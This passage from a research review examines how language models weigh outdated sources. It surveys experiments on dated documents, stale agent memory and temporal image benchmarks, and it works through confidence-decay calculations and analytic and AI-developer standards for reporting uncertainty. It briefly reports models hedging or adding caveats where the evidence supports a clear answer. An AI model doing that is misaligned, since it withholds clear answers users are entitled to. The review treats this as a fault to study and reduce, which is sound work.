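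Copying the state for the earlier date, when the document was valid, into the run with the later date moved the preference back towards the old answer by 7.8 logits in Llama and 23.1 in Qwen. Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities, and a shift of 7.8 multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 2,500. Copying in the opposite direction had the opposite effect. Copying the state at the document's own date, which was the same in both runs, moved the scores by 0.04 at most.

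The size of the shift is less impressive than it sounds because the copying took place at the very start of the model's processing. The state there holds little besides the date, so copying it was close to retyping the date. The date's influence reached the point where the model picks its answer mostly in the middle and later layers, at first through attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text. Some of the same attention components also helped with plain date comparisons and with checking whether a number exceeds a threshold. One group of components in Llama accounted for 39% of the effect in the expiry questions, 36% in date comparisons and 35% in number thresholds.

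Large models therefore seem to handle expiry as an ordinary comparison of two values. Stating the boundary gives them the second value, which would explain why it helped so much.

These results cover only two-choice questions on which the models already behaved well. Ahmed and colleagues don't claim that the same components control free-text answers or deployed systems. They also tried to repair a Qwen model by pushing its internal state towards the current answer. This corrected at most 2 of 14 medical answers and 1 of 14 legal ones, no better than pushing it in random directions.

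### Doubting a document and following it anyway

The small models could sometimes identify doubtful documents. In a separate experiment, they received the current and the outdated recommendation for each of the 87 medical questions, one at a time, with the source date and the evaluation date. They had to label each recommendation as current, superseded or uncertain.

| Model and document | Labelled current | Labelled superseded | Labelled uncertain |
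|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, current document | 86 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen 7B, outdated document | 10 | 1 | 76 |
| Llama 8B, current document | 48 | 39 | 0 |
| Llama 8B, outdated document | 0 | 87 | 0 |

The models often abandoned correct answers even when they doubted the document that changed their minds. In 49 cases, Qwen answered correctly on its own and called the outdated document uncertain, yet it abandoned its answer in 36 of them when given the document. Llama did so in 35 of 53 such cases.

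The models labeled the documents and answered the questions in separate prompts, and the answer prompt included an instruction to follow the document. The models therefore couldn't see their own labels when they answered. Llama's labels were also of little use, since it marked 39 of the 87 current documents as superseded, which would be false alarms under the definition used here.

Qwen's labels were better than Ahmed and colleagues suggest. Qwen rarely identified old advice as replaced, as they point out, but "uncertain" is a reasonable label when the model has no information that a document has expired. Its labels cast doubt on 77 of 87 outdated documents and only one current one. A system could check whether each source is still current in a separate step and attach the result to the answer as a flag. However, Qwen may have cast doubt on any document with an old year on it, so a fair test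 would include equally old documents that are still valid.

Asking for an explanation within the answer doesn't reliably make a model flag a conflict either. In *FutureBench* (2026), o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, answered 31 questions correctly and then got them wrong when the prompt included a false passage. When the researchers asked it to state what it knew, assess whether it agreed with the passage and then answer, it still adopted the false answer in 27 cases, without mentioning its earlier answer or a conflict. Some longer responses argued for the false claim. Because the model had already switched to a wrong answer on all 31 questions, 27 of 31 is not a general failure rate.

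### Wrong dates compared with other wrong facts

Models follow outdated documents, and they follow other kinds of wrong documents too. Researchers call it context compliance when a model answers from the retrieved text even though it conflicts with what the model learned in training. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three small models that answered from a misleading passage repeated its planted answer 59.6% of the time, gave the correct answer from memory only 4.3% of the time, and gave some other wrong answer the rest of the time.

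Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, compared four kinds of corrupted passage, one of which shifts the time of events. They altered the passages for 2,250 questions and tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with several prompts. An ordinary RAG prompt only supplies the passage. A "conflict-aware" prompt tells the model to override the passage if it contradicts established facts. The most elaborate prompt tells the model to write down both the answer the passage implies and its own answer, compare them, identify the claim that causes the conflict, and then decide.

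| Type of corrupted passage | Ordinary prompt | Conflict-aware prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped names | 58.4% | 79.3% | 88.0% |
| Logical contradiction | 56.0% | 75.4% | 83.2% |
| Shifted times | 68.8% | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| Distracting extra evidence | 68.8% | 69.2% | 69.9% |

The step-by-step prompt raised accuracy by almost 30 points for swapped names but by only 2.5 points for shifted times, which is too small to distinguish from chance. This may be because a wrong name is a single claim that a model can check against its memory, while a wrong time leaves every name in the passage plausible. If so, general advice to "watch for contradictions" won't help much with ageing sources, and a prompt that works for false documents may not work for old ones.

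The step-by-step prompt also made the model override correct passages, which lowered its accuracy on them to 67.2%, from 84.9% with the ordinary prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the altered passages, which may explain why three Claude models did better on them with an ordinary prompt (76% to 79%).

The same paper reports much lower accuracy, 15.0%, on 500 questions about popular misconceptions, such as whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. As a deliberate worst case, the only passage given with each question asserted the misconception. The step-by-step prompt raised accuracy to 62.0%. The researchers did not test the model on these questions without a passage, so it is unclear how much of the failure the passage caused.

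Ideally, a model would be more likely to doubt an old document about a fact that changes often. This may be possible, because Fierro and colleagues found that models internally represent changeable facts differently from fixed ones. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) reran the tests from MuLan and a similar dataset, DynamicQA, but reports that studies disagree about whether a document overrides a model's memory more easily for changeable facts or for fixed ones. So it is unclear whether a model would doubt a ten-year-old record of a building's tenant more than a ten-year-old record of its street name.

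### When the old and the new value are both in view

The previous section suggested giving the model the current fee page with one added line saying that the fee used to be €40. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) reports a small experiment relevant to whether the old fee would still mislead the model. The researchers wrote 200 short texts in which the second sentence corrects the first, for example by moving a meeting from Thursday to Monday, then measured how strongly models favoured each day when completing a sentence about the meeting.

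In eight of nine models with up to 70 billion parameters, the old value still pulled the prediction toward it after being corrected. The pull was 0.6 to 2.3 nats, so the odds of the old value were about 1.8 to 10 times as high as in a control condition. The models could still answer correctly, because if the right day starts out 1,000 times as likely as the wrong one, a tenfold pull leaves it 100 times as likely. But the result suggests that mentioning the old fee slightly raises the chance of a wrong answer, which could matter when the model is already unsure.

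Filtering can keep the old value out altogether. The re-ranking rule that Ahmed and colleagues tested weights similarity and recency equally, with a small bonus for wording that signals a replacement. Each question had one current and two outdated documents. With accurate dates, the rule cut the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 points, but many errors remained. For GPT-4o, the share fell from 70% to 61% on legal questions and from 62% to 53% on medical ones.

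When the dates were missing, the gain shrank to four points or less, and one of the four combinations got slightly worse. When the dates were wrong, the rule never selected the current document in any of the four subjects. A simpler setup, in which the current document carried a correct date and the system preferred the newest document, cut GPT-4o's overturned answers from 16 of 66 to none. Having correct dates seems to matter more than having a sophisticated rule.

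### Images of different ages

All of these tests use text. The available evidence on images covers parts of the planner's problem separately, but does not test the whole problem.

Part of this skill is recognizing change across a series of images. *GeoChrono* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ChronoBench, a set of 17,689 questions about satellite images of 500 areas in 39 US cities. A typical question includes six to eight images of the same place taken at different times. Three human experts provide the standard for comparison. The table gives results for questions that mark the place with a box.

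| Question | Human experts | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did this first appear here? | 97% | 58% | 42% |
| What has stood here, in order? | 90% | 21% | 20% |
| Which of these two was built first? | 100% | 78% | 71% |
| All 12 types of question | 92% | 57% | 56% |

The models are far behind people on the kind of question that would have mattered at Minab. Some of their errors come from misreading images rather than from reasoning about time. When Gemini 3 Flash only had to name what was at a marked place on a single date, it was right 66% of the time. A small open model that Li and colleagues trained on about 105,000 similar questions reached 78% overall, so part of the gap comes from a lack of training. *Decoding the Delta* (2026) found the same pattern with series of three images. General models such as GPT-4.1 stayed below 42%, while a specialised one reached 70%.

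Ordering is even harder without dates. In *Order Matters* (2026), models had to put four unlabelled historical pictures in order, such as scenes from the space race. One open LLaVA model got none of ten sets right and another got one, about what guessing would produce. Both models are weak by 2026 standards, so their results are little evidence of how a stronger model would do.

When a picture and a text disagree, vision-language models tend to side with the text, according to earlier work cited in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026). In that paper's own tests, models corrected a wrong object count in the question less often when the picture contained more objects. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) paired pictures with false captions, and every model tested became less accurate at reporting what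 was in the picture or the caption.

Models often don't notice such conflicts. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) uses street photographs with misleading text added. When asked whether the text fitted the scene, Gemini 2.5 Flash spotted 35.2% of the conflicts and GPT-4o mini spotted 13.9%.

Nobody has shown that this preference for text carries over to the planner's case. If it does, the planner's assistant would tend to wrongly believe the 2016 register over the 2024 photograph. But the text in these tests was false from the start, whereas the register entry was once true, and none of the conflicts involved dates. Adding a date to each source might or might not change the outcome.

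No published test appears to give a model an image and a document of different ages and score whether it notices the gap, let alone reports it. Some tests come close. *Chronological Blindness* (2026) asks models to estimate the time between two pictures of the same process, but "years" is the longest of its six options, so two-year and eight-year gaps get the same answer. *CrossTimeEdit* (2026) has a model compare old and current street views with old and current satellite images of the same spot, but it does this to check the quality of a dataset, not to test the model. *UrbanWell* (2026), which estimates living conditions from satellite and street images, avoids the problem by matching images from the same year for its single-year questions. That suits its purpose, but sources in real archives rarely match so neatly.

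### Agents that reuse what they read earlier

AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as search or file access, collect information of different ages as they work. For example, an agent might read a file, work for another hour, and then answer from what it read, even though someone may have edited the file since.

*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) tested this situation in 40 question-answering tasks. The agent searched a folder of documents in which a key fact was wrong. As soon as it had read the wrong version, the test program restored the right one, so the agent's notes were out of date but the folder held the correct answer. The table shows how many tasks each agent still answered correctly.

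| What the agent received after the change | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| A line saying that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| A comparison of the old and new text | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| The new text in place of the old | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Agents given no signal had no particular reason to reread the file, so the first row shows a lack of checking more than a failure to use a date. The second row is more telling, because the agents knew their information was out of date and could reread the file with one command, yet still got 9 to 17 of the 40 tasks wrong. A bare warning that a source may be stale changed their behaviour only somewhat, much as dates alone did in the experiments of Ahmed and colleagues. Specific information about what had changed worked much better.

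Replacing the old text was the most reliable of the three repairs and used the fewest tokens (the units of text that models process). Claude Sonnet 5 used about 503,000 with this method and 1.08 million with the comparison. But as with a search filter, the agent then can't tell the user that an earlier answer relied on the old value.

Agents that keep long-term memory between conversations face a similar problem. One benchmark numbers its facts and tells the system that a higher number means a newer fact, so the system can choose the current value without knowing any dates. Published systems still do badly on it, according to the abstract of *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*. The best of those it names answered 54% of single-step questions correctly, plain keyword search 48%, and Zep, a system designed around time, only 7%. On questions that combined several facts, none of 22 systems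 got above 7%.

Models can also fail to act on the latest value when they have it. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved memories included the correct, most recent value in 55 test episodes, and the agent acted on it in 30. Better retrieval barely changed this.

Agents also keep using commands that no longer work. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) changes some tool commands partway through a task and counts how often the agent tries the old ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so 0.93 times per task, Claude Sonnet 5 2.33 times and Qwen 3.6 27B 3.67 times. Giving agents a memory roughly halved the count for Gemini and cut it to 2.05 for Qwen, but raised it from 2.38 to 2.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A stored note can help an agent remember that a command has changed, but it can also preserve the old command.

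Some stale information is harder to trace because the agent never read the original. *ChurnBench* (2026), which tests agents on four changing business data sources, points out that replacing an outdated fact in memory does not correct a total that a program has already computed from it. The city's yearly count of warehouses per district, for example, would stay wrong after a clerk corrected the register.

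An agent can also settle on an incorrect reference date at an early step and carry it through every later one, as Huang, Jiang and colleagues describe in *M-TRACE*. An assistant that wrongly assumed the year was 2024 would misjudge the age of every source it weighed.

In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested the commercial AI search services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI between September and November 2026. They put secret codes on web pages they controlled and asked about them from different accounts. If a service gave a correct code without requesting the page again, it must have used a stored copy. All three services answered one user's question from a page fetched for another, and they largely ignored websites' instructions about how long a copy may be kept.

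After a page changed, answers could reflect the old version for 30 minutes to a day or more, and nothing in the answer showed the copy's age. A day's delay rarely matters for a tenant, but it can matter a great deal for a road closure, a product recall or a correction to a news story. If the service never gives the model a date, the model can't be at fault for ignoring it, and it can't flag the gap either.

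### Whether newer models do better

The central experiment on dates used only open models from 2024, the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The tests of corrupted passages ran between January and March 2026 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the 4.6 versions of Claude Sonnet and Opus. The strongest model tested on outdated documents was GPT-5.5, in June 2026, and the agent studies tested models up to Claude Sonnet 5. None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2 or the GPT-6 models, the leading systems at the end of 2026.

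The evidence on those newer systems is tentative and mixed. The swapped collection dates in the study by Oh and colleagues misled the older open models but barely misled GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which suggests progress in choosing between two dated versions. But GPT-5.5 abandoned 89% of its correct medical answers after seeing a single outdated line, which shows that a model can know the current advice and still drop it. An important difference is that the models had both versions to compare in the first test but only the old one in the second.

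The planner faces the harder case, in which the assistant has an old register entry, no newer entry to compare it with, and no date on which the entry stopped being true. Nobody seems to have measured whether the newest models would question such a source without prompting.

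## How much should confidence fall, and how should the answer say so?

In the planner's case, the 2016 register entry is still useful evidence, but treating it as current would be reckless. If someone can estimate how often buildings like this one change use, they can calculate how far to trust it.

### The chance that nothing has changed

An old source is evidence about the past. It tells the planner about today only if the fact has stayed the same since, so confidence in it has two parts:

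`chance it is true now ≈ chance it was true when recorded × chance it has not changed since`

The second part depends on how likely the fact is to change. If a fact has the same chance r of changing every year, it stays the same for one year with probability 1 − r and for t years with probability (1 − r)^t. For small r this is close to e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. The exponential form also works for months and days.

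Suppose the register was right about 95% of buildings when clerks made the entries, and 3% of warehouses are converted to another use each year. The entry is ten years old, so rt is 0.03 × 10 = 0.3 and e^(−0.3) is 0.74. Multiplying by 0.95 gives 0.70, so the assistant should be about 70% confident that the building is still a warehouse.

The playground next door in the 2024 photograph is evidence, though not proof, that the building is no longer a warehouse. If one warehouse in 50 stands beside a playground, compared with one former warehouse in ten, the photograph is five times as likely if the use has changed. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability, the odds that the building is still a warehouse are therefore divided by five. They fall from 0.70 to 0.30, or about 2.3 to 1, to about 0.47 to 1, a probability of about 32%.

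An assistant that treated the register as current would start at 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. The same photograph would cut those odds to 3.8 to 1, or 79%. This assistant would tell the planner that the building is probably a warehouse, while the other would use the same evidence to say that it probably isn't.

The remaining 68% covers all the other possibilities, including a nursery, flats or an empty building. The web page makes a nursery the most likely of these, but the page is undated, so it is hard to weigh.

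The photograph is two years old, and a stricter calculation would allow for that. Carrying the register entry forward eight years to 2024 gives 75%, applying the photograph there lowers this to 37%, and carrying the result forward to 2026 lowers it to 35%. The correction is small here, but it grows when the newer source is also old.

### What the formula assumes

The 3% is invented, and the result is sensitive to it. The table shows how the chance that the building is still a warehouse changes under different assumptions.

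| Assumption | Register only | Register and photograph |
|---|---|---|
| The register is current | 95% | 79% |
| 1% of warehouses change use each year | 86% | 55% |
| 3% change use each year | 70% | 32% |
| 10% change use each year | 35% | 10% |
| 3% change, and the system counts three copies of the entry as independent | 93% | 73% |

An assistant rarely knows r, but it can calculate the result for several plausible values of r and average those results, rather than averaging the rates first. Suppose half of all warehouses change use at 1% a year and half at 5%. After 30 years, 48% are still warehouses, whereas a single rate of 3% would predict 41%. Most of the fast-changing buildings change use early, so a single average rate makes very old records look less reliable than they are.

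Estimating r by counting changes recorded in the register would miss every case like the planner's building, which changed use without anyone filing a new entry. The estimate would therefore be too low exactly where the register is unreliable. Visiting a sample of buildings would give a better figure.

Each fact in a source also has its own rate. If tenancies last seven years on average, r for the tenant is about 14%, and the chance that the storage firm is still there after ten years is only 23%. The same entry therefore supports 70% confidence in "warehouse", 23% in the firm's name and nearly the original 95% in the street address.

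Some facts don't have a constant yearly chance of changing, because leases and terms of office end on known dates and laws lapse. If the storage firm had signed a lease until the end of 2019, the formula would give too little confidence in 2018 and too much in 2020. An assistant that knows a source's validity boundary should use it instead of the formula. Ahmed and colleagues found that stating the boundary explicitly helps larger models.

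The formula also assumes that changes never reverse. Suppose 1% of former warehouses become warehouses again each year. The chance that the building is a warehouse is then 75% instead of 74% after ten years, and 35% instead of 22% after 50 years. In the long run it settles at 25%, the share of such buildings that are warehouses at any given time, instead of falling toward zero. Confidence in an old record should therefore fall only to what a sensible person would guess without it.

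The last row of the table shows the effect of counting copies as independent sources. The commercial directory and the property website both repeat the 2016 entry. If the system starts from even odds and counts all three listings as independent, it reaches 93% confidence, even after correctly discounting each one for its age, and the photograph lowers that only to 73%. Treating the directory's 2025 date as the date of the information would be worse, because the register and directory alone would leave confidence at 85% after the photograph. A provenance record prevents both errors by showing that all three listings come from the same 2016 entry.

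Some software lowers confidence at the same rate for every kind of fact. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a memory for AI agents in which a stored fact's confidence halves every 30 days by default. If a user read that score as a probability, a street address stored at 95% would appear to have a 0.02% chance of being correct a year later. But the way the program stores confidence is worth copying. It keeps the original value and calculates the decay only when it reads the fact, so a developer can correct the rate later without losing anything.

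### Methods from sensor fusion

Engineers who track aircraft and ships faced this problem long before language models existed, since radar readings and position reports also arrive at different times. Their best-known tool is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960. It keeps an estimate of a quantity together with its uncertainty. Between measurements it increases the uncertainty, because the quantity may have changed. When a measurement arrives, it combines the old estimate with the new reading and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain.

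Suppose the planner wants to know how many lorries use a street each day. A careful count in 2016 found 400, with a typical error of 20. A rough estimate from 2024 photographs gives 250, with a typical error of 50. The filter uses the squares of these errors, called variances, which are 400 and 2,500. If traffic typically drifts by 30 lorries a year, each year adds 900 to the variance of the old count. By 2024 that variance has grown from 400 to 7,600.

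The weight on the new estimate is 7,600 ÷ (7,600 + 2,500), or 0.75, and the combined figure is about 287 lorries. Without the growth step, the weight would be 400 ÷ 2,900, or 0.14, and the combined figure would be 379, because the careful old count would outweigh the rough new one. After two more years of drift, to 2026, the estimate is still 287, with a typical error of about 61.

Uncertainty in this simple version grows without limit, which is wrong for a quantity that returns to a normal level. *Chronofy* handles that case, using the example of a patient with two potassium readings, one from yesterday and one from six months ago. Its formula for the variance of an old reading is:

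`variance now = N × (1 − e^(−2κt)) + M × e^(−2κt)`

M is the variance just after the test, N is the normal spread of the patient's potassium, and κ measures how quickly the level returns to normal. The variance starts at M and approaches N over time, so the six-month-old reading adds almost nothing to knowing what is typical for the patient. This limit corresponds to the 25% floor for warehouses.

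The formula implies that a reading loses value at the rate 2κ, which ties the decay to something a hospital could measure. The evidence for the rates is weaker. *Chronofy* proposes a fast decay of about 5.0 for vital signs such as pulse, but in its test on the records of 100 hospital patients, the best rate for vital signs was 0.001, fifty times slower than for laboratory results. The two figures may use different time units, but it is hard to see why a pulse reading should stay useful longer than a blood test. The test also measured how well the rates ranked search results, not whether they gave the right confidence.

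Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, can be used with categories such as "warehouse" and allows part of a source's weight to stay uncommitted. Discounting an old source moves weight from its claim to the uncommitted share. After the same discount as before, the register entry has 70% of its weight on "warehouse" and 30% uncommitted. A photograph that is five times as likely after a change as without one corresponds to 80% on "changed" and 20% uncommitted.

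| Source | Still a warehouse | Changed | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register entry, discounted for age | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Photograph | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Combined | 32% | 54% | 14% |

The method combines the two by multiplying the weights of every pair of claims. The pair "warehouse" and "changed" accounts for 56% of the total but is contradictory, so the method drops it and rescales the rest. This gives "warehouse" 32%, the same as Bayes' rule. Unlike Bayes' rule, the method leaves 14 points of the other 68% open because neither source settles them. That seems a fair description of what the assistant knows.

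The 56% measures how strongly the sources conflict, so a system could flag the conflict when the figure passes some limit. But rescaling hides the conflict from anyone who sees only the final figures. Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, objected that when two sources conflict almost completely, rescaling can produce near certainty in an answer that both thought very unlikely. Both methods still need r, because someone has to choose the discount.

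*Chronofy* also proposes a simpler rule, that confidence in an answer can't exceed confidence in its most decayed source. This makes sense when a conclusion depends on all its premises, such as the conclusion that no building along a route houses children. It works badly when several sources bear on the same question. If an answer cited the 2016 register alongside five fresh documents that confirmed a nursery, the rule would still cap confidence at 70%.

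The rule did poorly in the paper's own test on 897 news questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The freshness score separated right answers from wrong ones slightly worse than chance (0.479 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing), while the model's own confidence scored 0.556. The check flagged 84 of 341 confident wrong answers (25%), a lower rate than the roughly 29% it flagged among all answers. *Chronofy* attributes the weak result to the test, which supplied only relevant passages, so the scores varied little.

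### Whether models' confidence follows the age of their sources

No published study appears to vary only the age of a source and measure how a model's stated confidence responds. The nearest evidence concerns the age of the model's own knowledge. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, tested two question-answering systems built on 2018 data, using questions whose answers had been updated in 2021. About half the answers had changed. The accuracy of one system, DPR, fell from 37.9% to 17.1%. Its confidence didn't fall correspondingly, so its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 22 to 43 points.

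Zhang and Choi then trained a small model to predict how long a fact stays true, using dated facts from Wikidata and phrases such as "a new 12 month contract" in news stories. They lowered the system's confidence when the time since its training exceeded the predicted duration, which cut the calibration error by 50% to 60%. The predictions were within three years of the truth for 65% of facts, but some were so far off that the average error was more than eight years. It is encouraging that such rough estimates helped so much, because r may not be known exactly, although both systems are far weaker than current models.

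Current models may have some of the necessary knowledge. Fierro and colleagues found consistent differences in six models' confidence between facts that change and facts that don't. But they measured confidence in remembered facts, and retrieving a document seems to make confidence less reliable. In *Look It Up* (2025), models stated fairly well-calibrated confidence when they answered without searching. With web search, they became more accurate but also systematically overconfident. Models may treat finding a page as a reason for confidence, whatever the page's date.

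Having both the old and new versions of a fact doesn't necessarily help. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), the paper behind the MemStrata memory system, describes an agent that has stored "the timeout is 1800 seconds" and later "the timeout is 3600 seconds". If the agent can't tell which is current, it either declines to answer a question it could have answered, or it guesses, often giving the old value with full confidence.

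Studies of calibration have mostly left time out. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) excludes claims whose truth changes over time. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, trained models to adjust their confidence before answering according to the evidence supplied. This reduced the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, by up to 60%. The score can also serve as a training signal. With their method, confidence responds to how much evidence is present and which pieces, and in principle it could also respond to a source's age, though nobody has shown that it would.

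Until somebody does, ordinary software should calculate the discount, just as it should calculate the source's age.

### The answer each kind of conflict needs

A correct probability helps little if the answer presents it badly. Cattan and colleagues defined five ways search results can relate to each other and the response expected in each case, then had a model judge whether answers gave the expected response. The model's judgments matched people's on 89 of 100 answers. The table shows the results for their best system, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its "thinking" mode.

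| Relation between the sources | Queries | Expected response | Ordinary prompt | Model told the relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | A direct answer, with no alternatives or doubt | 78.4% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 115 | One answer that combines the parts, not framed as a debate | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | 115 | A neutral summary of the disagreement | 36.2% | 87.9% |
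| Outdated information | 62 | The newest information, with older sources mentioned optionally | 74.2% (with next row) | 80.3% (with next row) |
| Misinformation | 5 | The reliable answer, ignoring the false source | as above | as above |

Cattan and colleagues compare two responses to a question about how many people had been on the International Space Station. One gave 258 as of May 2022 and added that other sources put the number above 260. They marked it as wrong because it presents an old figure and a new one as rival opinions. The better response gave 279 as of March 2024 and then listed the older figures with their dates, so the reader can see that the count rose over time.

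Across six models, 59% to 68% of the answers to an ordinary prompt had the expected form, although 87% to 92% of answers contained the right fact where there was one. Telling the models the true relation raised the share with the expected form to 88% to 91%. A more realistic method, in which the model first works out the relation and then answers, improved on the ordinary prompt by nine points on average.

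Answers involving outdated information improved least with this help. Telling the model that the sources differed in age improved only about four of the roughly 66 answers in the combined group, too few to be sure of any effect. So recognising the cause is only part of the problem. When Cattan and colleagues read 40 failed answers, they found that models often hedged or listed several possible answers where the sources agreed or where one was merely old, even though the models had the information for a clear answer.

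Asking a model to look for conflicts can also lead it to find ones that don't exist. A prompt containing the full list of relations lowered the score for queries with no conflict from 78.4% to 71.0%. That drop matters because most questions in practice probably involve no conflict.

### What intelligence agencies and AI developers ask for

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, has written rules for how analysts report on ageing evidence. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive known as ICD 203, lists "age and continued currency of information" among the factors that analysts should describe when they judge a source. Analysts must also name the causes of their uncertainty, explain how it affects the conclusion, and, where appropriate, identify what would change their minds.

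ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206) requires each citation to include the date the source was issued, published or posted, or the date of online access if the posting date is unknown. Analysts must also add a description when the information in a source dates from a significantly different time than its publication. This rule separates valid time from record time, and following it would identify the property website that reposted the 2016 register in 2026. Using an access date as the fallback is riskier for a machine. Oh and colleagues found that older open models mistook such dates for evidence of freshness, so an assistant should at least label the date as the day it fetched the page.

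ODNI defines "unlikely" as a probability of 20% to 45%, "roughly even chance" as 45% to 55%, "likely" as 55% to 80%, and "very likely" as 80% to 95%. On this scale, a change of use at the planner's building is likely (68%) if the assistant allows for the register's age and unlikely (21%) if it doesn't.

The directive separates likelihood from the analyst's confidence in the basis for it, and forbids combining the two in one sentence. The planner's 68% depends on a guessed rate of change, and rates between 1% and 10% would move it anywhere from 45% to 90%. An honest report would call the change likely and say in a separate sentence that the estimate rests on thin evidence. The distinction has been hard to apply because, according to the National Intelligence University (NIU), the directive never defined levels of confidence, so analysts and agencies have used the term inconsistently.

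AI developers ask for something less formal. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, recommends expressing uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does, and more explicitly when a mistake would have serious consequences. It lists outdated information as one cause of uncertainty, whether because of the knowledge cutoff or because circumstances change quickly. It asks models to use ordinary phrases, such as "If my information is up to date", and to avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them.

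OpenAI also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Needless hedging is therefore a fault, but a smaller one than confident error.

One of OpenAI's examples shows how hard the rule is to apply. When asked for Paraguay's population, a model should search the web and report about 6.97 million as of January 2025, from the statistics site Worldometer. Answering with 6.11 million from the 2022 census counts as a violation because that figure is probably out of date. But the two figures differ by 14%, and Paraguay's population grows by only about 1% a year, so most of the gap must come from the difference in method between a census count and an estimate built on United Nations data. The newer figure isn't clearly better, and a careful answer would give both with their dates and sources. The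 recommended answer also doesn't round the estimate, although OpenAI elsewhere advises rounding uncertain figures.

OpenAI has since revised the document. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The question "Which storage firm rents this building?" contains such a premise.

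In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks the model to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to volunteer information the user would want. It also lists "excessive warnings, disclaimers, or caveats" among the faults of an overcautious model. It mentions weighing search results of differing reliability only as a topic on which it might give more specific guidance.

Neither company's document has a rule like ICD 206's for sources whose content is older than their publication date, though one would be easy to add. The documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the tests in earlier sections show that models often fall short of this.

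### A poor warning and a good one

A poor answer to the planner might read:

> This building is a warehouse. Please note that some information may be out of date, so verify important details independently.

The warning is true and useless. It doesn't identify the old source or its date, and it could follow any answer about anything. The first sentence also states as fact what the evidence makes only 32% likely. A better answer would be:

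> This is probably no longer a warehouse, and may be a nursery. The only warehouse listing I found dates from 2016. A 2024 photograph shows a playground beside the building, and an undated web page describes a nursery there. I suggest phoning or visiting before routing lorries past it.

The answer states its conclusion first, with the doubt included. It labels each source with a date or the word "undated", so the planner can see which way the evidence moved over time. The last sentence gives an easy way to settle the matter. The answer gives no percentage, in line with OpenAI's guidance, and here 32% would suggest more precision than a guessed rate can support. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* warns that users may trust a precise number too much even when the model is well calibrated on average.

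Whether to warn also depends on the stakes. Suppose the assistant has a newer listing and is 90% sure that a building is a warehouse. A courier with a parcel doesn't need to hear about the 10% chance that it's wrong. But a planner about to send heavy lorries past the building needs to know it might be a nursery, because a phone call to check is very little trouble compared with the harm it could prevent.

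### Why not warn every time

Warning about every old source is simple and never misses a gap that matters, but people may stop reading the warnings. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 400 of them cite a source more than two years old, and the source's age changes the answer in 50 of those. If the assistant flags all 400, seven in eight flags are false alarms. A more selective assistant might catch 40 of the 50 and raise 60 false alarms. It misses ten cases, but two in five of its flags matter, so users have more reason to read them. Which assistant protects people better depends on how quickly they learn to skip warnings.

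The best-known evidence that people learn to ignore constant warnings comes from hospitals. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Many overrides were reasonable because the alert was irrelevant to the patient. This supports the case against constant warnings, since doctors who are usually right to dismiss alerts may dismiss important ones too.

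Warnings in an AI's answer can help people answer questions more accurately, at least when the warnings are new to them. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers opened with a first-person expression of doubt, people agreed with the system less often and gave more correct answers themselves, apparently because they followed fewer of its mistakes. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. The experiment lasted one session, so it can't show whether the effect persists after people have seen many such warnings.

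Some systems add a second model to review the finished answer, which can easily produce many false alarms. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) studies such reviewers and counts their false alarms on correct answers in its results. It treats a document as out of date if another replaced it on or before the date in question. This test works for laws, but the planner's register entry would pass it because nobody ever filed a replacement. A reviewer for this kind of evidence would therefore need an estimate of how likely the recorded facts are to change, as well as a list of replacement documents.

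Nobody appears to have tested whether readers act on a warning about a source's age, as opposed to a warning of general doubt. A specific, dated flag like the one above gives the reader something to check. It also seems likely to hold attention longer than a standard disclaimer, but that is a guess.

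## How could a model be trained to do this?

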